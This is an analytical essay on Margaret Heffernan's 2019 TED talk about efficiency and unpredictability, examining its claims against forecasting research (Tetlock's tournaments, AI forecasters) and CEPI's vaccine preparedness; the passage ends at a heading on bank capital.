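# Margaret Heffernan's 2019 TED talk "The human skills we need in an unpredictable world"

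## What the talk says and how it was received

Margaret Heffernan's *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World* (2019) is a talk of just under 16 minutes about how people and organisations should prepare for events they cannot foresee. Heffernan, a writer and former chief executive, gave it at the TEDSummit conference in Edinburgh. She argues that much of the world has become too complex to forecast, that organisations built for efficiency cope badly when a forecast fails, and that growing dependence on technology weakens the human abilities they would then need. She argues mostly through stories and names no study, although researchers have studied all of these subjects at length.

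According to TED, Heffernan grew up in the Netherlands, studied at Cambridge, produced drama and documentaries for the BBC for 13 years and then ran five businesses. Three of these, according to her own biography (2026), were the American internet companies InfoMation, ZineZone and iCAST. Her 2011 book *Wilful Blindness*, on why companies full of capable people fail to spot major problems, was a finalist for the *Financial Times* and Goldman Sachs business book award. *Uncharted: How to Map the Future Together* came out in Britain in February 2020, seven months after the talk, and covers the same material at book length.

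Heffernan gave the talk on the morning of 24 July 2019, in a session with the economist Mariana Mazzucato and a sustainability executive from McDonald's, according to TED's session notes, *Business Unusual* (2019). TED's podcast, TED Talks Daily, released the recording on 1 August.

### The argument in her order

Heffernan opens with the example of an unnamed American supermarket chain. To make the business more efficient, its leaders replaced the teams that looked after meat, vegetables and bakery with software that gave each employee one task at a time. Heffernan likens this to scientific management, the early twentieth-century practice of splitting work into standard, timed steps. But the software could not predict when a customer would drop a box of eggs, a child would knock over a display, or the local high school would tell everybody to bring in coconuts the next day.

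Her first general claim, which follows from this, is that efficiency works well when you can predict exactly what you will need, but fails when you can't. Efficiency here means getting a planned output from the fewest resources, with nothing in reserve. If a shop has exactly enough staff for the tasks on the list, nobody is free to deal with the eggs.

She then argues that surprises are becoming normal because much of the world has gone from complicated to complex over the last 20 or 30 years. A complicated system has many parts, but its behaviour repeats regularly enough for experts to predict and control it. A complex system has patterns that do not repeat regularly, and small changes can have disproportionate effects. Expertise isn't always enough in a complex system, because the system keeps changing. She says that forecasters are reluctant to look more than 400 days ahead, and that people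 expect events such as another financial crash or forest fire without knowing when or where they will happen.

Heffernan then makes a stronger claim about efficiency, that in a world that defies forecasting it "specifically undermines and erodes our capacity to adapt and respond". If she is right, a manager can't pursue efficiency on ordinary days and count on improvising when a surprise comes, because the pursuit of efficiency will have eroded the ability to improvise.

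Heffernan's remedy is for managers to think "just in case", a play on "just in time", the practice of supplying goods or labour only when needed. Thinking "just in case" means preparing for events that are sure to happen but whose time, place and form nobody knows. She wants robustness, the ability to keep working after a surprise, which usually costs money because somebody has to pay for spare capacity or several options. Her examples include a coalition that develops vaccines for diseases that may never break out, and banks that hold more capital than they used to. She concedes that the robust choice is inefficient in each case, but does not say how much inefficiency is worth accepting.

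Heffernan recommends experiments to people stuck in organisations that still prize efficiency above all. She describes Dutch home-care nurses who decide for themselves what each patient needs, an English rugby club that took its players skiing in mid-season, and a London technology company that set aside a week for colleagues to praise each other's work. She also describes a failed attempt to apply the nurses' approach to the fire service, and says that failed experiments are often the only way to find out how the real world works.

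She draws five strengths from these stories: preparedness, coalition-building, imagination, experiments and bravery. She then says that dependence on technology is "asset-stripping" those skills, a term from finance for buying a company and selling off its valuable parts. Whenever people let a machine nudge them through a decision, interpret somebody's feelings or guide a conversation, they hand over something they could do themselves. In her examples, doctors who stare at digital records spend less time looking at their patients, and parents who use parenting apps know their children less well. People who spend their time with those whom software predicts they will like become less able to connect with anyone different. The audience applauded her warning that people who leave their thinking to machines gradually lose the ability to do it, and TED put that line under her photograph.

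Heffernan's last evidence comes from interviews with chief executives whose companies had nearly collapsed. Many of the men wept at the memory. When she asked what had kept them going, she reports, they all said friends and colleagues, not data or technology. She then asked a group of young, rising executives who their friends at work were. They looked blank and told her that they had no time for friends and that having them wasn't efficient.

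She ends by saying that anyone who claims to know the future is trying to own it, and that nobody can map it before getting there. But she says people have imagination, inventiveness and courage, and that if they hone these they "can make any future we choose".

Heffernan never mentions artificial intelligence by name in the talk. She criticizes "technology", "machines" and, in the supermarket example, an "algorithmic task allocator". Other material does connect AI to her argument. *Uncharted* has a passage on AI's reliance on irrelevant correlations, the blurb for Quinlan's podcast episode *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World with Margaret Heffernan* mentions AI and big data, and Heffernan's list of *Videos* includes two interviews from 2025 with AI in the title.

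### What the argument rests on

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, with the support she gives for each step, the talk looks like this:

1. Efficiency works only where people can predict what they will need. The supermarket story is the support, along with the common-sense point that a system with no slack cannot absorb a surprise.
2. Much of the world has become complex within a generation and now defies forecasting. Heffernan offers the 400-day remark, for which she gives no source, and a handful of recent surprises.
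3. Where forecasting fails, spare capacity, alliances and experiments serve people better than efficiency does. Here she has the most cases, though only the Dutch nurses come with figures.
4. Those practices draw on human skills such as imagination and bravery. She mostly takes this for granted.
5. Dependence on technology wears the skills away. She supports this with a run of "the more we do this, the less we can do that" sentences.

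Heffernan concludes that people should stop treating efficiency as their guiding principle, prepare for several futures at once, and protect and practise the skills that machines would otherwise take over.

Heffernan relies too heavily on the supermarket example. She gives no name or date for it, and no figures for costs, sales or staff before and after the change, so nobody can check whether the new system did worse overall than the teams it replaced. It is also unclear whether prediction was the problem. The old bakery team could not foresee a dropped box of eggs either, but its members could presumably notice the mess and leave what they were doing. Software that took reports of spills and sent the nearest person might also have coped. The story reasonably supports the case for slack and discretion, meaning that somebody has to be free to respond and allowed to, but it is much weaker evidence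 about forecasting.

The executives' testimony is moving but hard to generalise from. Heffernan does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, and she does not compare them with leaders who had equally loyal colleagues but still lost the company. The wording of the question also matters, because people asked what kept them going will tend to name other people, while some of them might name a bank loan if asked what saved the business.

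There is a wider gap between the middle of the talk and its last third. The examples of "just in case" are mostly decisions by organisations and governments: how much capital to hold, how many vaccines to develop, how many trading partners to seek. The complaint about technology concerns what apps do to the individuals who use them. Heffernan joins the two by calling all five of her strengths "skills". The word fits imagination and bravery well enough, but preparedness, in her own examples, looks more like a budget decision. A bank can hold more capital even if its staff have forgotten how to read a face, and vaccines are themselves a technology. A listener could accept her case for spare capacity and reject her criticism of machines, or the reverse, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

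### The response to the talk

TED's own summary shifted the emphasis. It describes the talk as explaining why we need "less tech and more messy human skills", and lists those skills as imagination, humility and bravery. Heffernan never uses the word "humility" in the talk, and she warns against growing dependence on technology but doesn't quite ask for less of it. Some other accounts of the talk follow the summary rather than the transcript. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Human Skills We Need for an Unpredictable World*, a page of professional reading for its members, lists the same three skills.

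The number of people who have watched the talk is only roughly known. An undated Japanese-English copy of TED's page for the talk shows 2,773,555 views. The larger numbers in circulation are for all of Heffernan's TED talks combined, which have been seen by over 17 million people, according to her June 2026 biography.

The talk's transcript is among the source files of a Brown University computer science course, and a class at Syracuse University discussed the talk alongside one by the software entrepreneur Jason Fried on why people get so little done in offices. *Embracing Uncertainty* (2024) recommends it to readers at the University of Connecticut. The Australian air force page is the most interesting of these because it applies Heffernan's argument to the air force itself. Its author writes that efficiency is embedded in the force's strategy and policy. The force seems to be continuously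 reviewing itself for savings, the author adds, and may not always get this right. The author ends by asking whether there is a balance to strike between scientific management and human innovation. Heffernan's talk offers little on that question, since she argues against putting efficiency first and does not discuss where it should still take priority.

Publishers of digests for managers reduced the talk to advice. Tollet, in *Efficiency versus the unexpected*, drew three lessons from it (put preparedness before efficiency, experiment, and have faith in human skills) and called it masterly. getAbstract's *Margaret Heffernan*, a profile for business readers, combines the talk and *Uncharted* into one set of messages. According to its summary, planning for all scenarios may be inefficient but is the most robust way to meet the future. That goes beyond Heffernan, who argued that nobody can plan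 for epidemics in detail, only prepare for them.

The pandemic brought the talk new attention. Hardy (2021), in a review also titled *The human skills we need in an unpredictable world*, found it timely because Heffernan had spoken just before COVID-19. Hardy noted that schools do not typically teach the five strengths and proposed building a staff training day around them. The talk looked prescient because Heffernan had used epidemics as her main example of an event that is certain to happen but at an unknown date. But the pandemic bears only on that part of her argument, and not on other questions such as whether parenting apps make worse parents.

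In *When is efficiency bad?*, the software developer Siderite mildly criticised the talk, calling it "a bit overreaching" and joking that by trying to do too much it was itself not very efficient. Siderite liked the technical half, the idea that efficiency suits only what people can measure and that trial and error works better for innovation, but was less interested in the humanistic half. This reflects the same division between organisations and individuals, with Siderite keeping the part that was useful at work. The other recorded responses to the talk are mostly brief endorsements, and longer criticism appears in reviews of the book.

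### Reviews of *Uncharted*

The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2020) liked *Uncharted*, which he reviewed for the *Financial Times*. He described it as an engaging ramble through people's attempts to predict, control or embrace the future, and considered its reliance on stories a strength. He wrote that good books about clever thinking offer theory and evidence, whereas Heffernan has written a different kind of book and wants readers to engage with particular people and draw their own conclusions. He also complained that a physicist called Nessi becomes "Mr Messi", and that he had to read a passage on healthcare several times to understand it. Heffernan's site (*Media Reviews*, 2020) quotes him as finding the book "wise and appealingly human" but omits the first half of his sentence, where he also calls it messy and occasionally frustrating.

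Harford's defence of storytelling is fair for a book meant to change how its readers look at things, but it works less well for the talk, which relies on stories to support general claims about what efficiency and technology do to people.

The most sustained criticism comes from the Moscow sociologist Trotsuk (2021), whose long essay *Excessive Faith in Certainty and Its Public Proponents* discusses the edition of Heffernan's book with an added chapter on the pandemic. Trotsuk recommends the book as good sociological reading but says it is not scientific, and doubts the publisher's description of Heffernan as a Karl Popper for the 21st century.

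Her essay also helps explain the talk, because it sets out reasoning that Heffernan had no time for on stage. The book gives an argument for her remark that people who claim to know the future are trying to own it, which on its own sounds like a slur on forecasters. Heffernan holds that every forecast depends on a simplified model, so somebody has chosen what to leave out, and that forecasters' own beliefs about how the world works, and often a customer's preferences, influence that choice. The forecast can then turn into propaganda. The more people believe a prediction, the less they question it and the more likely it is to come true, which suits anyone with a product to sell. This doesn't show that a given forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to ask who made it.

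Trotsuk's first objections concern experiments. She asks who pays for them, who decides their aims and timing, and what happens to people who refuse to take part. Heffernan presents the sudden move to home working in 2020 as an experiment that often raised productivity and trust. Trotsuk answers that it suited people with a spare room and exhausted many others. The same questions apply to the talk, whose stories come from the people who ran the experiments or gained by them. The supermarket's software was also an experiment, and the staff affected by it had not asked for it.

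She is also not convinced that organisations in a crisis are wrong to settle on a single plan instead of widening their options. Sometimes they lack the means to do anything else, and sometimes experience of earlier crises justifies the plan.

Trotsuk's largest complaint is that the book's outlook is "too-optimistic and even utopian". Heffernan writes as though people and nations were free to choose between surrendering to the future and taking part in it, but Trotsuk thinks too many of them face limits that leave no such choice. If people have all this creativity and freedom, she asks, why do they still live in an increasingly technologised and dehumanised world? The objection applies directly to the talk's final sentence, which also fits poorly with the rest of the talk. Heffernan describes a world where small changes have outsized effects that nobody can foresee. People in such a world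 can act and prepare, but it is much less clear how they could choose a particular future and bring it about.

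## Complex systems and the limits of forecasting

Heffernan's argument against efficiency depends on forecasts failing. She expects them to fail because complex systems have irregular patterns, small changes in them can have large effects, and they change too fast for expertise to keep up.

### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is much older than the talk. In his 1948 essay *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver described three kinds of problem. Physics had long handled problems with a few variables well, and statistics could describe those with very many independent parts, such as the molecules of a gas. Neither method worked for problems of "organized complexity", where a moderately large number of parts all affect one another, as in a living cell or an economy.

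David Snowden and Mary Boone presented a related framework to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. In their example, a Ferrari is complicated because an expert mechanic can take it apart and reassemble it unchanged, while a rainforest is complex because it is always changing and people can explain what happened only in hindsight.

The finance professor Rick Nason comes closest to Heffernan's wording. In *The Critical Difference Between Complex and Complicated*, Kinni (2017) writes that Nason calls an issue complicated if people can separate its parts and handle them by fixed rules. Pumping oil from miles below the Gulf of Mexico is complicated, because a company that has worked out how to do it can keep doing it. Merging two companies with very different cultures is complex, because what worked last time may not work again.

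Nason applies these labels to particular problems rather than to the world as a whole, and Heffernan later did the same. She told Bryant (2021), in *Our Mental Models For Trying To Forecast The Future Just Don’t Work*, that organisations often contain both kinds of condition, and that leaders should first work out which parts of the business are which. She called scientific management "absolutely perfect" for the complicated parts. This is more careful than her position in the talk, where she described efficiency as a "myth" that has captured organisations.

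### How a small error ruins a forecast

A one-line rule illustrates the claim about small changes. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who has the exact starting number can calculate all the later ones.

Now suppose the true starting number is 0.3 but a forecaster measures it as 0.3001. After five steps the forecast is still very good, at 0.086 compared with a true value of 0.088. After 12 steps the forecast is 0.147 and the true value is 0.554. One step later they are 0.500 and 0.988.

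The error roughly doubles at each step on average, so after n steps it is about 0.0001 × 2ⁿ. At n = 13 it is 0.82, which is most of the range between 0 and 1, and the forecast is useless. Making the first error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only three or four steps, because three or four doublings cancel the improvement. To forecast 26 steps instead of 13, the forecaster would have to measure the starting value about 8,000 times more precisely.

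The example has the sensitivity that Heffernan describes, but not the constant change that outpaces experts. Its rule stays the same, so expert knowledge of it never goes out of date. People who forecast markets or wars face both sensitivity and changing rules.

In this example, how often x falls within a given range is still predictable over a long run. From almost any starting number, x spends half its steps below 0.5 and about a fifth of them below 0.1, even though nobody with an imperfect measurement can predict where it will be at step 40. Weather and climate differ in a similar way. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that information about the weather stops being useful within days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades or more.

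Heffernan's "just in case" advice depends on this kind of predictability, because nobody can prepare for everything. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political forecasts, argued in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that people have to decide which dangers to prepare for and need probabilities to do it.

### Did the world turn complex within a generation?

Heffernan dates the change from complicated to complex to the last 20 or 30 years, or roughly the 1990s. She gives no measure of complexity in the talk, and the opening of her book *Uncharted* casts doubt on the date. According to Dialogue Review, the book begins with three American forecasters, Roger Babson, Irving Fisher and Warren Persons, and how the Great Depression damaged them. The Richmond Fed recounts that Fisher announced on 15 October 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently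 high plateau", nine days before the crash began. Either the world was already complex in 1929, in which case the change did not happen in the 1990s, or forecasters can also fail badly in a world that is only complicated.

The three men did not all fail in the same way. Babson told a business conference on 5 September 1929 that a crash was coming "and it may be terrific", according to Financial History (2026). Prices dropped at once, recovered, and then collapsed in October. But he had been giving such warnings since the mid-1920s, so an investor who sold at the first one would have missed years of rising prices. Babson was right that a crash would come but had little idea when. Heffernan describes the Bank of England's position today in almost the same terms.

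Heffernan makes the best case for her claim in *Prepare for Surprises* (2021), where she attributes the change to globalisation combined with pervasive communications. Apple makes the iPhone with materials and suppliers from more than 20 countries, so a strike, a flood or a trade war in any of them can disrupt production. Campaigns such as MeToo cross borders instantly and catch companies unprepared. Her explanation is plausible because more links give a shock more ways to spread, and faster communication leaves less time to react. But links can also soften a shock, because a company with suppliers in many countries may be able to replace one that fails.

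More recently, Heffernan (2025) said in *Margaret Heffernan on embracing uncertainty* that the window for accurate prediction "has shrunk". Showing this would require scoring the same kinds of forecast in the same way several decades apart. She cites no such comparison, so her claim about a shrinking window has no evidence behind it yet, though her claim about links is a reasonable hypothesis.

### The 400-day claim

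In later interviews, Heffernan went from saying that forecasters are reluctant to look beyond 400 days to saying that they can't. She told Aubrey (2021), in *How to Thrive in Uncharted Times*, that even superforecasters, the people who ranked among the most accurate in large, scored forecasting tournaments, can see only about 400 days ahead. She put the limit for everyone else at about 150 days. She told Bryant that the figures came from Tetlock's early research.

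Heffernan doesn't name her source, but her figures probably come from a slide in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016). It reports that teams of superforecasters saw things 400 days ahead as well as regular forecasters saw them 150 days ahead. Tetlock used the figures to compare the two groups, not to set a limit on how far ahead either could forecast. He likened the result to an eye chart. If one person can read from 40 feet what another can read only from 15, the first has better eyesight, but 40 feet isn't necessarily the limit of what they can see.

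The figures also vary between accounts. At the Edge class in 2015, Tetlock compared 400 days with about 80. In his book *Superforecasting*, which Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. All these figures support the view that some people forecast much better than others, but none of them measures how far ahead forecasts stop being accurate.

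The numbers come from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held a tournament in which five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year it grouped the most accurate 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams.

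The project won the tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts, partly by training people to avoid common errors of judgment. Luck can't explain much of this, since about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. But the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, so the tournament was poorly suited to detecting a limit on accurate forecasting at 400 days, even if one exists.

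The project does give Heffernan some support on expertise. One of its superforecasters, Bill Flack, was a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who had never published on world politics. In another session of the Edge class, Tetlock said that he and a colleague had invited well-known pundits to take part and that more than 90 percent had declined. This is some evidence that experts are reluctant to have their forecasts scored, but that reluctance has little to do with how far ahead they are forecasting.

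### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also studied much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists about events up to 25 years away. It became possible to score the answers in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes and secession.

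Tetlock's forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts 90 percent on an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. As a baseline, the researchers calculated the score for using the average frequency of change as the forecast in every case. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequency,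 which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and distance | Baseline | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After 25 years, the specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still much more accurate than the generalists'. The specialists had given an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did go nuclear in that time and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the generalists had given 52 and 13 percent. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998,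 and North Korea did in 2006.

The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, while nobody has equally good principles for predicting when a country will break up.

The samples were small and the questions hand-picked, as the researchers concede. A sceptic can also fairly object that any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil, but the researchers found that the specialists still did better when only the countries that did go nuclear counted as hard cases. The result also depends on how history happened to turn out. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent and the generalists put it at 18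 percent, so one nuclear war would have made the generalists look more accurate.

Even so, on one important subject people could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones 25 years ahead, so a general limit of 400 days is wrong. Heffernan's pessimism fits better for faster-moving events, and Tetlock used to express a similar view. In *Superforecasting* he wrote that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had declined toward chance by five years out, and that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

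### AI forecasters

Heffernan also told Bryant that AI won't help in complex environments because it relies on historical data, but good human forecasters rely on it too. According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project asked trained volunteers which of its principles they had used for each forecast, and only comparison with similar past cases correlated with greater accuracy.

By 2026, AI systems had come close to the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* places both on an approximate scale where random guessing scores −20, an average person 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI forecasting system scores about 30, professional superforecasters about 35, and the best human team in ideal conditions between 40 and 50.

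People disagree about how much better AI can get at forecasting than humans. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, thinks humans may already be near the limit of accuracy. In the study, these markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on cinema takings. Most of the remaining error might be due to chance, which no forecaster can remove.

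The Astral Codex Ten article puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best humans. In reply to Reeves, it argues that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. Professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world affairs, beat a constant guess of 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, while the equivalent gain in the football data was 0.04.

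That is a good reason not to apply the football result to politics, but it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be. He estimates this with three analogies, one of them with the progress of chess computers, and gets a maximum score for AI of between 56 and 85. If a prediction market gives 50 percent to an event that will happen, an AI at those levels would give it between 54 and 62 percent on average. He admits that these are rough guesses, but even the most optimistic leaves a great deal of uncertainty. Heffernan's reason for dismissing AI looks wrong, but her view that nobody can get certainty from a forecast holds up well.

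### What would settle the question

People's and machines' scores on short-term questions can't show how far ahead either can forecast. A forecaster who does better than others at six months may do no better at ten years. A prediction can also score badly at its deadline and prove largely right later. Tetlock describes a forecaster who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, with Russia fixated on Crimea and using oil and gas as a weapon. The forecaster scored terribly, but much of what he described happened in 2014.

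A proper test would ask people the same kinds of question about events 100 days, 400 days, five years and ten years ahead, and compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, such as how often the event happened in the past. The forecast horizon is the point beyond which their forecasts no longer beat the baseline. It would almost certainly differ between elections, wars and oil prices, so no single number would apply to all of them.

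Old predictions are of little use for this. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many past long-range forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and most allowed no comparison with a baseline. The choice of questions also matters a great deal, since easy ones make forecasters look too good and impossible ones make them look too bad. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters and sceptics each nominate hard but fair questions for the other side, and say beforehand how much a given result would change their minds. Repeating the 1988 and 1997 questions with today's forecasters would also begin to test whether the forecasting horizon has shrunk, although the answers would take another 25 years.

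Even this test would cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. A supermarket manager could probably estimate how often customers make strange requests, but would be unlikely to think of a question about coconuts.

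## Preparing just in case, and what became of the talk's examples

"So we can't plan," Heffernan says of epidemics. "But we can prepare." Roughly, planning requires knowing what will happen and when, while preparing only requires knowing what kind of thing will happen, so that people can collect whatever would help with many versions of it. Nobody could have planned for the coconuts, for example, but the supermarket could have kept an employee free to go and find some.

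The same month, vaccine researchers Gouglas and Marsh (2019) also used the phrase "just-in-case" in *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases*. They described a "just-in-case" gap, in which nobody had a vaccine ready for the large trials that show whether it protects people when an epidemic broke out. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which Heffernan praises, exists to fill that gap. According to CEPI's *2021 Annual Progress Report* (2023), Norway, India, two foundations and the World Economic Forum launched it in 2017, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Scientists had worked on an Ebola vaccine for over a decade, but health workers could not use it until more than a year into the epidemic.

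### What spare options are worth

If each candidate vaccine has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others, then a funder who backs five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one vaccine, because all five will fail 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). With ten candidates, the chance of getting at least one rises to 89 percent. The second candidate adds 16 percentage points but the tenth adds fewer than three, so at some point adding another is no longer worthwhile.

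The gain is much smaller if the candidates can fail for the same reason. Suppose they all rely on a new technology that has a 50 percent chance of not working in people, and that each has a 40 percent chance of success if the technology does work. Each candidate still has a 20 percent chance overall, but five of them now give only a 46 percent chance of a vaccine. Ten give just under 50 percent, and adding more can't raise the chance above 50. The funder would gain more from a candidate that uses a different technology than from an eleventh that uses the same one.

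The real odds are worse than 20 percent. Gouglas and Marsh cite evidence that fewer than one in ten vaccine candidates gets from the laboratory to the end of mid-sized human trials. At the end of 2019, CEPI was funding 19 candidates for five diseases, or about four per disease. If each of four candidates independently has a 10 percent chance of getting that far, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent.

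### The reply from efficiency

An operations manager could accept all of this and still defend efficiency, because standard inventory theory allows for reserves. Suppose running one unit short costs a shop nine times as much as having one left over. Another unit is worth stocking as long as nine times the chance of selling it exceeds the chance of not selling it, which means the chance of selling it must be above one in ten. The shop should therefore stock enough to meet demand on 90 percent of days. If daily demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that means 126 units. The extra 26 look wasteful on most days, but holding fewer would cost more in the long run. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

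The same goes for staff. If customers arrive at random at a counter with one clerk, and each takes a random time to serve, the average wait is four times the average service time when the clerk is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 times the average service time when the clerk is busy 95 percent of the time. A manager who leaves nobody idle has measured efficiency badly, by counting wages and ignoring the cost of delay. On this view, Heffernan is attacking bad accounting, and she sometimes comes close to agreeing. In her 2020 article *‘Efficiency makes everything better’ is a dangerous myth*, she writes that filling every intensive care bed "looks efficient when in reality it's dangerous".

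Her answer is that the formula needs a known distribution of demand, which people lack in a complex system. This is a good answer. If the standard deviation in the shop were really 60 instead of 20, the right stock would be 177 units, and a manager who held 126 would run short on a third of days instead of a tenth. But for this shop, misjudging the spread of demand is a much bigger problem than not knowing the shape of the distribution. The economist Herbert Scarf showed in 1958 how to choose a stock knowing only the average and the standard deviation, by guarding against the worst demand pattern consistent with them. In this example his method gives 127 units, almost the same as the original 126.

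One of Heffernan's later examples supports the case for efficiency. She says that aircraft have more engines than they need, in case one fails. But engine failures are among the best-recorded events in industry, and regulators let twin-engine jets fly hours from the nearest airport because they know how rarely both engines fail. Airlines have been replacing four-engine aircraft with two-engine ones for the same reason. The newer aircraft still have a reserve, but engineers have calculated how large it needs to be.

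The calculation is harder for epidemics, but CEPI tried it anyway. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes how CEPI assessed 16 projects that would together have cost $390 million, when it had about $140 million to spend. Reviewers estimated each project's chance of success, a survey measured how much experts valued different technologies, and a computer searched for the combination with the highest expected value. Heffernan presents CEPI as usefully inefficient, but it used an efficiency calculation to choose its spare options.

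The calculation assumed that projects using the same type of technology would fail independently, although the experts did value a second chance with the same technology less than the first. The best combination had only a 54 percent chance of being better than the runner-up, and Gouglas and Marsh called the uncertainty extreme. The model was probably better than choosing by instinct, but its inputs were largely educated guesses, as Heffernan would expect.

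### CEPI's vaccines

CEPI's *2019 Annual Progress Report* (2020) describes how prepared it was when Covid-19 emerged. Besides the 19 vaccine candidates, it was funding three technologies for making vaccines quickly against an unknown disease, and it had committed up to $456 million in all. It had no stockpile of experimental vaccines yet and did not expect the first before the end of 2022.

CEPI puts the economic and social cost of the West African Ebola epidemic at over $53 billion. Roughly, then, the inefficiency would be worth accepting if spending $456 million raised the chance of preventing one such epidemic by about one percentage point. The real threshold is higher, because the money did not cover the largest trials or mass production, but the case for CEPI holds even if its chances of success are fairly low.

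In January 2020, when there were 581 known cases of COVID-19 worldwide, CEPI began funding vaccines against it. CEPI eventually backed 14 candidates, and by May 2024 WHO had listed five of them for emergency use (WHO, 2024).

| Outcome | CEPI-backed COVID-19 candidates |
|---|---|
| Listed by WHO in 2021 | AstraZeneca/Oxford, Moderna, Novavax |
| Listed by WHO in 2023 or 2024 | SK Bioscience, Biological E |
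| Discontinued by January 2022 | CureVac, Merck/Themis, University of Queensland |
| In trials in January 2022, not listed by May 2024 | Clover, Gritstone, Inovio, University of Hong Kong, VBI, Zerun/Walvax |

Five out of 14 is a very good result by the usual standards of vaccine development. But the candidates were not independent, because all 14 targeted all or part of the spike protein on the virus's surface. If the spike had been a bad target, they would probably all have failed.

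The three technologies that CEPI had funded for exactly this situation did worse. CureVac, the University of Queensland and Imperial College London all switched to COVID-19, but none got a vaccine to the public. CureVac's vaccine was 48 percent effective, compared with over 90 percent for rivals such as Moderna's, according to *CureVac scraps its first-generation COVID-19 vaccine candidate, shares tumble* (Meyer, 2021). Queensland's used parts of an HIV protein and caused false positives in HIV tests, as The Conversation reported. Imperial's team abandoned its plans for a large trial to work on improved vaccines, according to *Counting on COVID-19 Vaccine*. These failures don't show that CEPI chose foolishly, because three independent projects, each with a 20 percent chance of success, will all fail about half the time.

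Preparation for a different disease helped more. CEPI had been funding Oxford's vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* lists that vaccine as already in human trials in November 2019. Oxford used the same carrier virus for its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna and Novavax joined CEPI's portfolio only after the outbreak began. CEPI gave Moderna nearly $1 million and Novavax up to $399 million, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, so it deserves much more credit for Novavax than for Moderna.

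The pandemic also supports what Heffernan said about building relationships early. CEPI says its existing contracts let it redirect its partners to COVID-19 within weeks. But this took them off other work. CEPI had planned for three Nipah vaccines to start human trials and two Lassa vaccines to reach mid-sized trials by the end of 2021. Only one Nipah vaccine and no Lassa vaccines did. CEPI blames much of the delay on COVID-19.

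Having several good vaccines did not produce enough doses either. COVAX, the scheme that CEPI ran with WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi to supply vaccines worldwide, aimed to secure two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered its billionth in January 2022. For *Summary of Findings of COVAX R&D and Manufacturing Investment Review*, Glassman, Viehbacher and colleagues interviewed 11 people who helped choose COVAX's investments, including CEPI's chief executive. The interviewees thought that backing many technologies had worked, but that the funding was "entirely inadequate" and that they had neglected manufacturing. They also questioned whether COVAX had kept too many candidates going after the winners were clear. Heffernan gives no advice on when to stop paying for spare options.

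### Bank capital

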